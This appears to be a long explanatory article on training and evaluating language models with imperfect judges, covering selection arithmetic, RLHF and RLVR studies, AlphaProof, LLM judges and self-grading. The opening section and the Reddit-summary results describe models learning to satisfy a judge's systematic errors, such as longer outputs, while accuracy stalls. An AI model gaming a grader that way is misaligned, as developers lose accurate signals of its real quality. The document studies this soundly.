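The climb to 94% assumes that the judge's errors are independent from round to round. If the judge accepts a wrong answer once, it has only a 10% chance of accepting that answer the next time. A careful reader who is sometimes tired makes roughly this kind of mistake.

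Other judges make the same mistake every time, as a test suite does when none of its tests covers a certain bug. Suppose the judge accepts the same tenth of the wrong answers every time. The first round goes as before, but afterward the model writes only answers that the judge accepts, so further rounds have nothing to remove. The share of right answers stays at 15.5%, while the judge's approval rate approaches 100%.

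| Rounds of training | Fresh errors: right answers | Fresh errors: approved | Repeated errors: right answers | Repeated errors: approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 12% | 2% | 12% |
| 1 | 15.5% | 22% | 15.5% | nearly 100% |
| 2 | 62% | 60% | 15.5% | nearly 100% |
| 3 | 94% | 85% | 15.5% | nearly 100% |

A developer who watched only the approval rate would prefer the run with repeated errors, which is the one that failed.

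Taking a majority vote of several judges helps when their errors are independent. If three judges each accept 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, the majority accepts about 97% of right answers and 3% of wrong ones, which raises the ratio of the two rates from 9 to about 35. Running the same test suite three times would not help, because it would repeat the same errors.

Most judges fall between these extremes. A reward model gives the same answer the same score each time, so its errors repeat until developers retrain it. But a mistake on one prompt does not always carry over to others. A faulty method may produce the right number for one maths problem by chance and fail on the next fifty, so a model that trains on thousands of problems gains little from using it. Errors last when they follow a pattern the model can learn, such as higher scores for longer answers, and a model tends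 to learn such patterns over long training.

### Choosing the best of many answers

Selection also works without any training. In *best-of-n sampling*, the model writes $n$ answers to a prompt and the user receives the one that the judge scores highest. If each answer is right with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of them is right is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts, a batch of 64 answers has a 73% chance of containing at least one correct answer. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, that chance falls to 0.006%, and the model would need almost 700,000 attempts to bring it to 50%.

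The judge still has to find the right answer in the batch. A perfect proof checker would achieve the full 73%. The judge from the earlier example would accept about one right answer and six wrong ones from a typical batch. Picking one of these at random gives a right answer 15.5% of the time, the same as after one round of training. But best-of-64 sampling requires 64 answers every time someone asks a question, while training requires the extra answers only once.

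The formula also implies that selection stops working when right answers are too rare. If they come up once in a million attempts, a batch of practical size will probably contain none, and a judge that only passes or fails answers will have nothing to select.

A judge that can rank failed answers is less restricted than one that can only recognize success. Suppose a good answer needs three separate improvements, and each appears independently in 2% of attempts. All three appear together in only eight attempts in a million. But if the judge prefers answers with more of these improvements to answers with fewer, training can make the first improvement common, then the second, then the third. The model eventually writes answers it had almost no chance of writing at the start.

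### Evidence from robots, summaries and proofs

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) first showed that the method works at scale, on simulated robots and video games. The researchers wanted to teach tasks that people can recognise but not demonstrate, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human's. A person watched two clips of the robot, each lasting one to two seconds, and chose the better one. A reward model trained on these choices graded the robot's practice, so people had to judge less than 1% of it.

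A simulated hopping robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat it after the researchers themselves judged 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. They did not know how to write a formula that would reward a backflip, and a person cannot easily demonstrate one by controlling the robot's joints. An untrained robot presumably never performs a whole backflip by accident, so the early comparisons would have been between clumsy movements, some closer to a flip than others.

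Two video games in the same study suggest that the loop depends on whether people can judge the clips they are shown. In the driving game Enduro, a standard program learning from the game's score made slow progress, because random driving rarely overtakes another car. People tended to prefer clips that showed any progress towards overtaking, and the program that learned from their choices did better than the one that learned from the score. In the game Qbert, the program trained on human choices never got past the first level. The researchers suspect that the short clips were too confusing to judge.

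Stiennon and colleagues applied the approach to language in 2020 by training models to summarise Reddit posts. The models' teachers were the people who wrote the posts, whose own summaries the models first learned to copy. After training on grades, a model with 1.3 billion parameters wrote summaries that the labellers preferred to the posters' own 61% of the time. The labellers preferred the summaries of a model ten times larger that had only copied the posters 43% of the time.

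Some of this advantage arose because the graded models had learned to write longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered their scores by about five points, but people still preferred the summaries of a graded model with 6.7 billion parameters to the posters' own about 65% of the time. Its summaries received full marks for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 20% for a model of the same size trained only to imitate human summaries. The training worked even though the labellers disagreed with one another on more than a quarter of pairs, as the arithmetic predicts if most of their errors were independent. However, the posters were writing casually, and an expert would have been harder to beat.

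Meta relied on the same effect in training its Llama 2 chat models in 2023. The company paid people to write target answers but stopped after 27,540. Its researchers compared 180 of these with answers from the model trained on them, and the model's answers were often just as good. Meta moved much of its effort to having annotators compare answers, and collected more than a million comparisons. Its researchers argued that copying limits a model to the writing ability of the best annotators, whereas annotators can usefully compare answers that are better than any they could write. They offered this as an explanation for the results but did not test it separately.

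Llama 2's early training was close to repeated best-of-n sampling. The model wrote several answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the best, and the developers fine-tuned the model on it. Selection can preserve a skill only if the skill keeps appearing in the answers being judged. The third version, trained only on answers from the second, was unexpectedly worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming lines. The developers largely solved the problem by adding the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data.

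AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, replaced the human judge with the proof checker Lean. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes its training. After pretraining on code and mathematical text, a network of 3 billion parameters learned by copying about 300,000 individual steps from proofs that people had written for Lean. In the main stage of training, the system learned from its own attempts. At each step, the network suggested several ways to continue the proof, and a search program explored the most promising ones. Each attempt ended in a proof or disproof that Lean accepted, or in a timeout. Training made the successful steps more likely.

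This needed far more problems than people had written in Lean. The team therefore used a language model to translate about a million maths problems from ordinary language into roughly 80 million formal ones. Translation errors did little harm, because the system could still try to prove or disprove a mistranslated problem. During the main stage, AlphaProof solved more and more competition problems that were not in its training data.

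At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest one in the competition. Together with a separate geometry system, it scored as many points as a silver medallist, though it needed days of computation, far more time than the contestants had. For the most difficult problems, it generated many variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and trained on those first. The easier variants let it learn from successes when it could not yet solve the original problem. On two sets of competition problems, this method raised the share solved by 15 percentage points over a long search alone.

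Proof checkers have since helped AI systems solve problems that no person had solved, so no demonstrator could have written target answers for them. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas et al., 2026) reports on an agent that resolved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. A simpler agent, which alternated between writing proofs with a language model and checking them with Lean, resolved the same nine but cost more on the hardest. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a broad set of further results by an internal model on open problems, along with Lean versions of proofs. In the Erdős work, Lean selected proofs while the agents were searching, so the result is evidence for selection in general and not specifically for training against a proof checker.

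### Copying a weaker teacher

A model can also pass its teacher by copying it, within limits. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a much weaker, GPT-2-level model, and GPT-4 outperformed its teacher. With an extra training term that reinforced its own confident answers, GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5 on a range of language tasks. The improvement was much smaller for predicting which of two chat answers people would prefer.

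A student model can become more accurate than its teacher if the teacher's errors are random rather than systematic. Suppose a teacher labels statements as true or false and is right 70% of the time, with its errors scattered at random. A student that learned these labels perfectly would give the right label a probability of 70%, so it would always be right if it answered with its most probable label. But if the teacher always gets the same kind of statement wrong, the student learns that error too.

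This works best for short labels, which can be right or wrong only as a whole. If each step of a twenty-step solution is right 95% of the time, the whole solution is free of errors only 36% of the time. A model that samples its own solutions step by step at the same accuracy does no better. Later experiments with long, flawed targets, including those by Ren's and Hou's groups, had mixed results.

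The student in Burns's experiments already had most of the ability it needed from pretraining, and the weak labels mainly specified the task. A judge can identify which of a student's own answers are wrong, which the weak labels could not do, and it can keep doing so as the answers improve.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

A model can pass its teacher without gaining new abilities. If a pretrained model already writes an answer better than its teacher's once in fifty attempts, selection only has to make such answers common. Researchers disagree about whether training on grades does more than this. Some think it mostly *sharpens* the model, concentrating probability on good answers the model could already write. Others think it can also teach the model to solve problems that were out of its reach.

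*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for sharpening. It compares models before and after reinforcement learning on maths, coding and questions about images, using *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. This is ordinary accuracy when $k$ is 1, and with hundreds of attempts it gives a rough idea of how many problems the model can solve at all.

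The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one maths benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. In another experiment, training raised accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share solved within 256 attempts fell. On AIME 2024, a hard school competition, the original model could solve almost all the problems that a trained model could.

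Yue and colleagues found that generating more answers per prompt during training helped slightly, as did sampling more randomly afterwards, but neither brought the trained model back to the original's level. In contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 did better than the original at every number of attempts. They conclude that the training methods of the time were limited by the original model, though they do not rule out that longer training or better exploration could go further. Much more could still be gained even from sharpening, since with all six training algorithms they compared, a single attempt by the trained model was more than 40 points behind 256 attempts by the original.

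A model with many attempts can get the right answer by chance. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that made 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore counted a problem as solved only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. They compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on 17,000 maths problems.

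When only final answers counted, the results matched the pattern Yue's group found. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which came out after the original model was trained and so could not have been in its data. Two easier benchmarks showed little difference, because the original model could already solve most of their problems with correct reasoning. A fifth benchmark, with many physics problems unlike those in training, showed no improvement.

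Wen and colleagues also explain why checking only the final answer can improve the reasoning. Sound reasoning leads to the right number more often than unsound reasoning does. Like the imperfect judge in the arithmetic above, the answer check therefore sometimes accepts bad reasoning but is more likely to accept good reasoning.

Yue's group had considered guessing too. They read the solutions to the AIME 2024 problems that each model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. They found correct reasoning for five of six problems from the original model and four of six from the trained one. This check was careful but covered very few problems. Wen's group covered far more by having another language model judge the reasoning, and checked doubtful cases by hand. That judge had learned from a model trained with reinforcement learning, so it could conceivably favour solutions written in that model's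 style.

Guessing cannot explain the results in coding, where a program has to pass a set of tests. Yue and colleagues saw the original models catch up with the trained ones, as in maths, but Wen and colleagues found that two other trained models kept their lead over the model they started from, mainly on medium and hard problems. Whether training reaches new problems therefore seems to depend on how developers carry it out.

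**Gains hidden by losses.** A model can learn to solve new problems even while the total number it can solve falls. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed individual problems through the training of a 7-billion-parameter maths model. Some problems that the original model failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training. A larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolvable, so the total fell.

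They trace the losses to training on problems the model can already solve within a few attempts. In standard training, the model writes perhaps eight answers per problem. If one of them is right, the success rate is probably near one in eight, and at that rate the model is almost certain to succeed within 256 attempts. More training on the problem can raise accuracy on a single attempt but can barely raise the chance of success within 256. It also shifts probability towards the solutions the model already writes most often and away from rarer ones that other problems may need. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training data, average accuracy on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

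When Chen's group trained a model only on problems where all eight of its answers had failed, the share of problems it solved within 256 attempts rose above the original model's on both benchmarks. The usual method subtracts the group's average grade from each answer's grade, so a group of answers that all failed would have no effect. Chen's group instead gave each wrong answer a grade of −1 and did not subtract the average. This makes the sampled wrong answers less likely and leaves more probability for other answers, including right ones the model has not yet written.

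They then developed a method that gives most weight to problems with few or no successes. The percentages of problems solved were:

| Model | MATH-500, one attempt | MATH-500, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, one attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.5 | 96.2 | 7.4 | 53.3 |
| After GRPO | 77.5 | 93.0 | 10.8 | 46.7 |
| After the method of Chen and colleagues | 75.6 | 96.6 | 9.9 | 63.3 |

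The method slightly lowers single-attempt accuracy but keeps more problems solvable when the model has several attempts. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the rise from 53.3% to 63.3% is a difference of three problems.

*Flat-RLVR* (2026) also found both gains and losses. After standard training, the model could no longer solve 6.3% of the problems that the original model could solve, but it could solve 5.4% that the original could not. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, tracked a 1-billion-parameter model on school arithmetic and found no loss. First-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and the share solved within 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, or from 121 to 124 of the 128 problems tested.

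Bangera and Gupta also inserted errors into worked solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the model's internal activity. The classifiers did about equally well on all 13 saved versions of the model, which suggests that training had not changed how the model represents arithmetic errors. Bangera and Gupta take this as support for sharpening. But a model could learn to use the same representation more effectively, and a small model doing easy arithmetic is a weak test of whether training can make hard problems solvable.

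All these counts depend partly on luck. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, there is a 77% chance that it will fail all of 256 attempts. Some of the problems that seem to become solvable or unsolvable during training will therefore have been solvable on rare attempts the whole time. Losing those rare solutions can still matter to users. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that problems a model solves only occasionally are the ones where extra attempts are worth paying for, and recommends that developers treat protecting rare solutions, strengthening reliable ones and finding new ones as separate tasks.

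Setlur and Kumar, of Carnegie Mellon University, argue that both sides are right about different kinds of training. They expect sharpening when developers limit the model to short answers, use a narrow set of problems and grade answers only as right or wrong, because the easiest way to raise the average grade is to repeat solutions that already worked. They expect discoveries when the model has room to combine skills it already has, such as solving part of a problem, checking the result and revising the plan.

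Suppose a model gets a problem right on 20% of attempts, and its own check accepts 90% of right attempts and 10% of wrong ones. If it keeps starting again until an attempt passes the check, its final answer is right 69% of the time, compared with 20% if it gives its first attempt. Answers that include checking and retrying would therefore earn better grades, and training would make them more common.

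The untrained model may almost never write an answer like that. If it checks and retries only one time in twenty at each opportunity, it will do so five times in a row about three times in ten million. Although the model had every skill in the chain before training, the whole chain is practically new. Training can build it gradually, because one round of checking already earns better grades than none. Setlur and Kumar say that models trained this way can solve harder problems when developers let them run for longer than they did in training.

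They also tested more detailed grades. When they graded only final answers, the trained model rarely solved a hard maths problem that the earlier model could not. When they also graded the progress made at each step, the trained model solved many problems that the earlier model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. As with the robot's backflip, the judge could select partly successful attempts before any attempt fully succeeded.

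AlphaProof's results also point to more than sharpening. After training, it solved about 30% of a set of past Olympiad problems with only 300 steps of search per problem. According to Hubert and colleagues, earlier versions could not reach that level even with vastly more search. Unlike an ordinary language model, AlphaProof has a search program and a judge that checks every step. Its main training used the equivalent of 4,000 Google AI chips running for 20 days, while most experiments on either side of the dispute were far smaller.

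If a model never succeeds at a problem or at any useful part of it, developers can bring in a teacher. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses repeated sampling to find problems at or beyond the edge of a model's ability. A teacher then guides the model on those problems, and reinforcement learning makes the new methods reliable. This raised both single-attempt accuracy and the share of problems solved within 256 attempts for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. The teacher must already be able to solve the problems, or at least show how to begin.

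## Whether a model can grade questions it cannot answer

When neither people nor a program can grade every answer, developers often prompt a second language model to do it. This judge may be good at spotting a poor summary, but for a question with one right answer, it has to determine whether the answer is correct. An examiner who cannot solve a problem would normally use an answer key, but new or very hard problems may not have one.

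### Marking with and without an answer key

In 2025, researchers tested how much a judge depends on the answer key. They had experts write BFF-Bench, a set of 160 hard questions about business and finance, many of which require calculation. They added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a popular test of chat assistants. GPT-4 had written the reference answers for MT-Bench, and 15 of the 40 were wrong or inconsistent, so the researchers corrected them by hand.

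Six models, from a small Gemma model to GPT-4o, each answered all 200 questions, for a total of 1,200 answers. Analysts with finance degrees, three per answer, marked the answers against correct references and counted any answer with a mistake as wrong. The researchers dropped the 13% of cases where the analysts reached no clear verdict.

Five of the models then acted as judges. They marked single answers as right or wrong and picked the better answer from pairs with one right and one wrong answer. They did both tasks with no reference answer, with their own answer as the reference, and with the human-written answer as the reference.

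The researchers measured how well each judge agreed with the analysts using *Cohen's kappa*, which allows for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of verdicts on which the two sides agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

When GPT-4o graded pairs of responses using its own answers as references, its kappa was 0.78 on questions it could answer and 0.14 on questions it could not. If chance agreement is 50%, these kappas correspond to 89% and 57% agreement. GPT-4o answered 68% of the finance questions correctly, more than any other model, so its average agreement over all the questions hid much of its weakness at grading the ones it got wrong.

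A human-written reference answer greatly improved grading on questions the judge could not answer itself, but made little difference on the others. With such a reference, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 could judge better than the much larger GPT-4o could without one. A judge that has a reference only needs to compare two answers, which is easier than working out the right one.

The references helped because they were correct. Those written by GPT-4o worked about as well as those written by people, once people had confirmed that they were right. Developers can therefore let a model draft the references and pay experts to check them. The check is worth paying for, because references with deliberate mistakes led judges to fail many correct answers, and did more harm than references taken from unrelated questions. GPT-4o occasionally rejected a bad reference when judging. For example, when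 a reference swapped the descriptions of annuities and individual retirement accounts, GPT-4o pointed out the error and passed the correct answer.

### When grading means solving

*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) offers a simple model of why grading fails. Without a reference answer, a judge can rely only on its own ability to solve the problem, so it silently works out an answer and grades against that answer. Researchers can measure this ability by giving the judge the question alone.

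In the simplest case, the judge passes an answer only if it matches its own. Suppose a question has $k$ possible answers, the judge finds the right one with probability $c$, and its mistakes are spread evenly over the others. It then passes right answers with probability $c$ and wrong ones with probability

$$\frac{1-c}{k-1}$$

With four options, a judge that is right 70% of the time passes 70% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. One round of selection by this judge multiplies the odds of a right answer by seven. A judge that is right 40% of the time passes 40% and 20%, which only doubles the odds. At 25%, the accuracy of guessing, the two rates are equal, so a model can't learn anything from the grades.

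Open-ended questions look more promising if the policy and the judge make mistakes independently, because they will then rarely reach the same wrong number. Even a judge that is seldom right would pass few wrong answers, although it would also fail most of the right ones. But language models' mistakes are often not independent. If a question leads both the policy and the judge to the same wrong answer, the judge passes that answer and fails the right one.

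A judge avoids all this if it can test the answer directly, for example by multiplying two proposed factors. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, looked for this difference in 37 language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They measured how much a judge improves a set of answers by filtering it:

$$\text{gain} = \text{share right among accepted answers} - \text{share right among all answers}$$

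The gain was higher for Sudoku, school maths, and logic puzzles with a list of conditions to satisfy. It was lower for specialised science and general knowledge, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. Checking the product of two matrices (tables of numbers) also has no obvious shortcut, since a judge would normally redo the multiplication.

A model needs some skill to grade even answers that are easy to check. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave models 288 four-by-four Sudoku puzzles and had each model grade its own solutions. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering by its own grades raised this to 25.8%. Versions with 7 billion parameters or fewer solved about 2% or less, and their grades did not help, although checking a grid only requires looking for repeated digits. Song and colleagues suspect that the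 smaller models' pretraining data included examples of checking maths solutions but not of checking Sudoku grids.

These were general models following a prompt. Training can produce a much better judge for a narrow task, as it did with Razin and colleagues' small route-checking model.

### How many human labels a judge can save

Developers also use judges to evaluate finished models, and a weak judge can rank them in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and passes a model's answer only when it matches the judge's own. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, so the judge fails it only on those 5 and scores it 95. Model B gets the same 80 right and 10 more, so the judge scores it 90. Model B is better but scores lower because it is right more often on the questions the judge gets wrong.

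*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that this reversal always happens on yes-or-no questions if the tested models get everything right that the judge does. Real models' correct answers overlap less neatly. When the researchers used Llama 3 70B, which was right 79% of the time, to rank ten leading models on a multiple-choice exam, the order was badly scrambled but not fully reversed.

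Developers can correct the judge's bias by having people label a small sample of the answers. The average difference between the human labels and the judge's grades on that sample shows how generous or harsh the judge is. The developers then adjust the judge's average grade on a much larger set by that amount.

Dorner and colleagues asked how many human labels a judge can save when some human labels are used to correct its verdicts. They proved that it saves at most half, compared with using human labels alone, when the judge's verdicts are correct no more often than the tested model's answers are. The limit applies to right-or-wrong grading by a judge that is correct at least half the time. It holds for every correction method that gives the right result on average and treats the questions as interchangeable, however many answers the judge grades.

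Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge gives 100 wrong verdicts. The judge is most useful if it fails all 100 wrong answers and mistakenly fails 100 right ones. Every answer it passes is then right, but so are half of the 200 answers it fails.

The number of labels needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance, which measures how uncertain each label is. Without the judge, the variance is $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$. With the judge, only the answers it fails are uncertain. These are a fifth of the total and half of them are right, so the variance is $0.2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.05$, and the developers still need 56% as many human labels as they would without the judge. A judge that passes 50 wrong answers and fails 50 right ones also makes 100 mistakes, but the developers would then need about 80% as many labels.

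The general argument follows the same lines. If the model is right with probability $b$, the variance without a judge is $b(1-b)$. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge no more accurate than the model leaves a variance of at least $(1-b)/2$. The share of labels still needed is therefore at least

$$\frac{(1-b)/2}{b(1-b)} = \frac{1}{2b}$$

Since $b$ cannot be more than 1, this is never less than one half.

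Savings in practice were often much smaller. In the main experiments with right-or-wrong verdicts, a judge could save more than half of the labels only when a leading model graded the far weaker Llama 2 7B. A more accurate judge could save more, up to three quarters of the labels if it makes half as many mistakes as the model it grades. The limit doesn't apply to tasks that are much easier to judge than to do, but Dorner and colleagues point out that it applies equally to poorly instructed human markers.

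It assumes that developers know nothing in advance about the judge's errors on a particular model, because those errors can differ greatly between models. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes in its estimate the rates at which a judge passes right and wrong answers. This could in principle save more, but only if developers have reliable information about those rates.

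The theorem limits what a judge can measure but leaves open whether a weak judge can train a better model. As with selection, random errors matter less than systematic ones. Dorner and colleagues simulated a judge that had the right answer only 60% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong one at random, and it ranked the ten leading models almost perfectly. Llama 3 was more accurate but ranked them much worse, because its errors were systematic. Developers who train against such a judge still need many human labels to check whether the training worked.

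### A preference for its own answers

A judge is most likely to share a mistake when the answer it is grading is its own. In the BFF-Bench experiment, judges passed their own wrong answers more often than those written by others, whichever reference they received. The difference was especially large when judges had no reference or used one they had written themselves. A human-written reference reduced both total errors and this favouritism.

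Lu and colleagues found that the preference extends to answers that resemble the judge's own. They compared how 12 models wrote their solutions, and the more alike two models' solutions were, the more often one model accepted the other's wrong answers. Judging improved a model's answers most when the judge came from a different family, such as a DeepSeek model grading Qwen. It helped less when the judge came from the same family and least when a model graded itself.

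Training that made models better at solving problems increased this contrast. After reasoning training, Qwen3 models became better judges of other families' answers but accepted more of their own mistakes. Self-grading may add so little partly because the model already checked its work while solving the problem. If it missed a mistake then, it will often miss it again. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5.

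Developers who can't afford an answer key can therefore get more accurate grades by choosing a judge unlike the policy. This helps only where the two models make different mistakes, and models trained on mostly the same text may still have many mistakes in common.

### Training a model on its own grades

Some developers have the policy act as its own judge, because this needs neither people nor a stronger model. To study how far this can go, Song and colleagues had models write 128 answers to each question and grade every one. They measured the generation-verification gap as the difference in quality between the accepted answers and the full set. This is nearly the same as Lu and colleagues' gain, except that it compares answers within each question. A gap of 5 points means that a model could become 5 points more accurate by learning to write only answers it accepts.

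On two sets of maths problems, the smallest models could not improve by using their own grades with nearly any form of grading, although they solved some of the problems. Larger models could improve this way. With the more reliable forms of grading, the share of the possible improvement that a model could gain from its own grades rose steadily with the computing power used in pretraining. The models graded generously, and when they gave scores from one to ten, ten was always the most common score.

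The gap nearly vanished on factual questions. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% of 3,610 trivia questions correctly, and filtering its answers by its own grades changed that accuracy by less than one percentage point. Song and colleagues think that a model either has learned a fact or has not, and that having it check its answers adds little.

Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters then went through several rounds of this process, answering grade-school maths problems and training on the answers they had accepted. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about as fast for the large models as for the small ones. This resembles the earlier example of a judge that repeats its errors.

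The models solved more problems when given a few attempts at each, but fewer when given many. Song and colleagues suggest that the models failed to recognise some rare correct answers and settled on wrong ones. Part of the first round's improvement came only from the models learning to put the answer where the test expected it.

Combining several forms of grading helped a little. On maths, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 had a gap of 2.1 to 2.5 points when it used any one of three forms, and 3.7 points when it kept only the answers that passed all three. The model's grading mistakes only partly overlapped across the three forms.

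Self-grading can therefore make a model more reliable at tasks it can already do some of the time, but the improvement soon stops unless training adds something new, such as an answer key, a test or a different judge. Song and colleagues used older models that had only been pretrained, but the newer reasoning models in Lu and colleagues' study gained even less from grading themselves.

### Facts a model recognises but cannot recall

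In 2024, researchers discussed a "generative AI paradox", in which models produce good answers but cannot reliably evaluate them. Those results came from models that are now several generations old. More recent models can sometimes reliably evaluate answers they cannot produce, even on factual questions.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, asked GPT 5.4 for the final scores of basketball games played around 2013. It gave the right score half the time. When the question supplied a score and asked whether it was correct, GPT 5.4 accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones. At these rates, if it judged one true and one false score for the same game, it would accept only the true one about 70% of the time and only the false one about 2% of the time. Otherwise, it would accept both or neither.

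This is a clear case of a model grading better than it answers. If GPT 5.4 judged its own scores equally well, filtering them would raise the share that are correct from 50% to about 87%. That is probably too optimistic, because the researchers supplied the false scores. A model already finds its own wrong scores plausible, so they are harder for it to reject. This may be why Song and colleagues, who had models grade their own answers, found almost no gap on trivia. Davidson and colleagues did not test whether the gap they found can be used to improve a model.

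Researchers fine-tuned eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a disease that does not exist, and tested them throughout. The models learned to recognise the facts before they could state them. When the researchers then trained them on unrelated facts, recall collapsed while recognition declined more slowly. Recognising a fact takes only a yes or no, whereas stating it means getting every token right.

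A model is better at grading than answering only on facts that appeared in its training data often enough for it to recognise them but too rarely for it to recall them. GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could both recognise and recall recent stock-market prices, which many sources report, but did much worse on old lottery numbers. More reasoning made no meaningful difference to recall or to overall recognition.

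The researchers also changed the answer to an invented fact and trained the models on the new version. The models then gave the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers. A judge that retains outdated facts could likewise pass an answer that the policy has correctly learned to stop giving.

### Marking mathematical proofs

Proofs in ordinary language are harder to check than a Sudoku grid but easier to check than the answer to a trivia question. There is no simple test for them, but a reader can follow an argument without having discovered it. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) describes a system that relies on this by using the same model to write and grade competition proofs.

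Small models come close to large ones in how accurately they grade proofs. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compared four open models with two leading commercial ones on competition proofs that people had graded. The smaller models were at most about 10% less accurate, but up to 25% less consistent when they graded the same proof again. With a set of prompts that each targeted a particular kind of mistake, Qwen3.5-35B matched Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller model had the mathematical knowledge to check the proofs, but did not reliably use it when given only a general instruction to grade them. If small models are further behind large ones at writing such proofs, as one would expect, this is evidence that checking them takes less ability than writing them.

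*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) found that most leading models can get close to the human grade for an olympiad proof, but even the strongest seldom match it exactly. Close grades may be good enough to tell a promising attempt from a hopeless one, but they are less useful for choosing between two nearly complete proofs. GRPO can also turn a small grading error into a large difference in advantage.

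Many of the errors come from grading too generously. In *QEDBench* (2026), a study of university-level proofs, the human graders' consensus was 67.7%, compared with 72.2% for DeepSeek-V3 and 90.2% for Llama 4 Maverick. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) found that models marking real students' work tend to be lenient when a solution looks plausible or ends with the right answer. In two of the cases it describes, the judge correctly named the student's main error but still gave too many points. Clearer marking instructions might help such a judge more than better mathematical ability would.

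Grading is harder when the judge finds a gap in a proof but cannot tell how serious it is. The gap might take one line to fill, or it might contain the whole difficulty of the problem. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* observes that the judge may have to solve the problem to find out which, so it cannot estimate how many points to deduct. A new idea can even lower the score of an attempt that has made real progress, because the judge notices the new obstacles the idea raises. Training on such grades would discourage the policy from taking the steps it most needs to learn.

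## Grading when there is no single correct answer

A mathematical proof is valid or invalid, even if the judge cannot tell which. But nobody could write an answer key for many of the things people ask of a language model, such as a wedding speech, a pension plan or advice about changing jobs. Saying that these tasks have no known correct answer can mean four different things, and a judge can teach more in some of these cases than in others.

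### Four situations

The simplest case is a task with many acceptable answers. A grade for a summary or a wedding speech measures its quality relative to other attempts, and two excellent attempts may not share a single sentence. The judge still has an advantage over the writer. For example, the labellers of the Reddit summaries could recognise summaries better than the posters' own without agreeing on an ideal one.

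Sometimes a correct answer exists but the judge doesn't have it, as with the cause of a patient's unusual symptoms or the tax due on a complicated sale. The judge can then teach what it cannot solve only if it can check an answer without first finding it. Otherwise, its grade measures how convincing the answer seems, or how closely it matches the judge's own.

For a pension plan or a long-range forecast, the result is known only years later. Until then, a grade reflects the judge's own prediction. The eventual result is a real check, but a single result is noisy. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 60% while another says 90%. A common penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The penalties are 0.16 and 0.01 if the event happens, and 0.36 and 0.81 if it does not. The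 overconfident forecaster gets the lower penalty six times in ten, and only the average over many questions, 0.24 against 0.33, is lower for the accurate forecaster. Developers can collect many results at once by asking about events that took place after the model's pretraining data ends. This works for elections and share prices, but not for a plan that nobody carried out.

On matters of taste or values, a grade measures what the judges like or approve of. A person can pick the funnier of two jokes without being able to write either, so judging is still easier than writing when the goal is to suit that person's taste. But other people may disagree about which joke is funnier. On a question of values, such as how a model should discuss abortion, skill at judging does not settle whose judgement should count.

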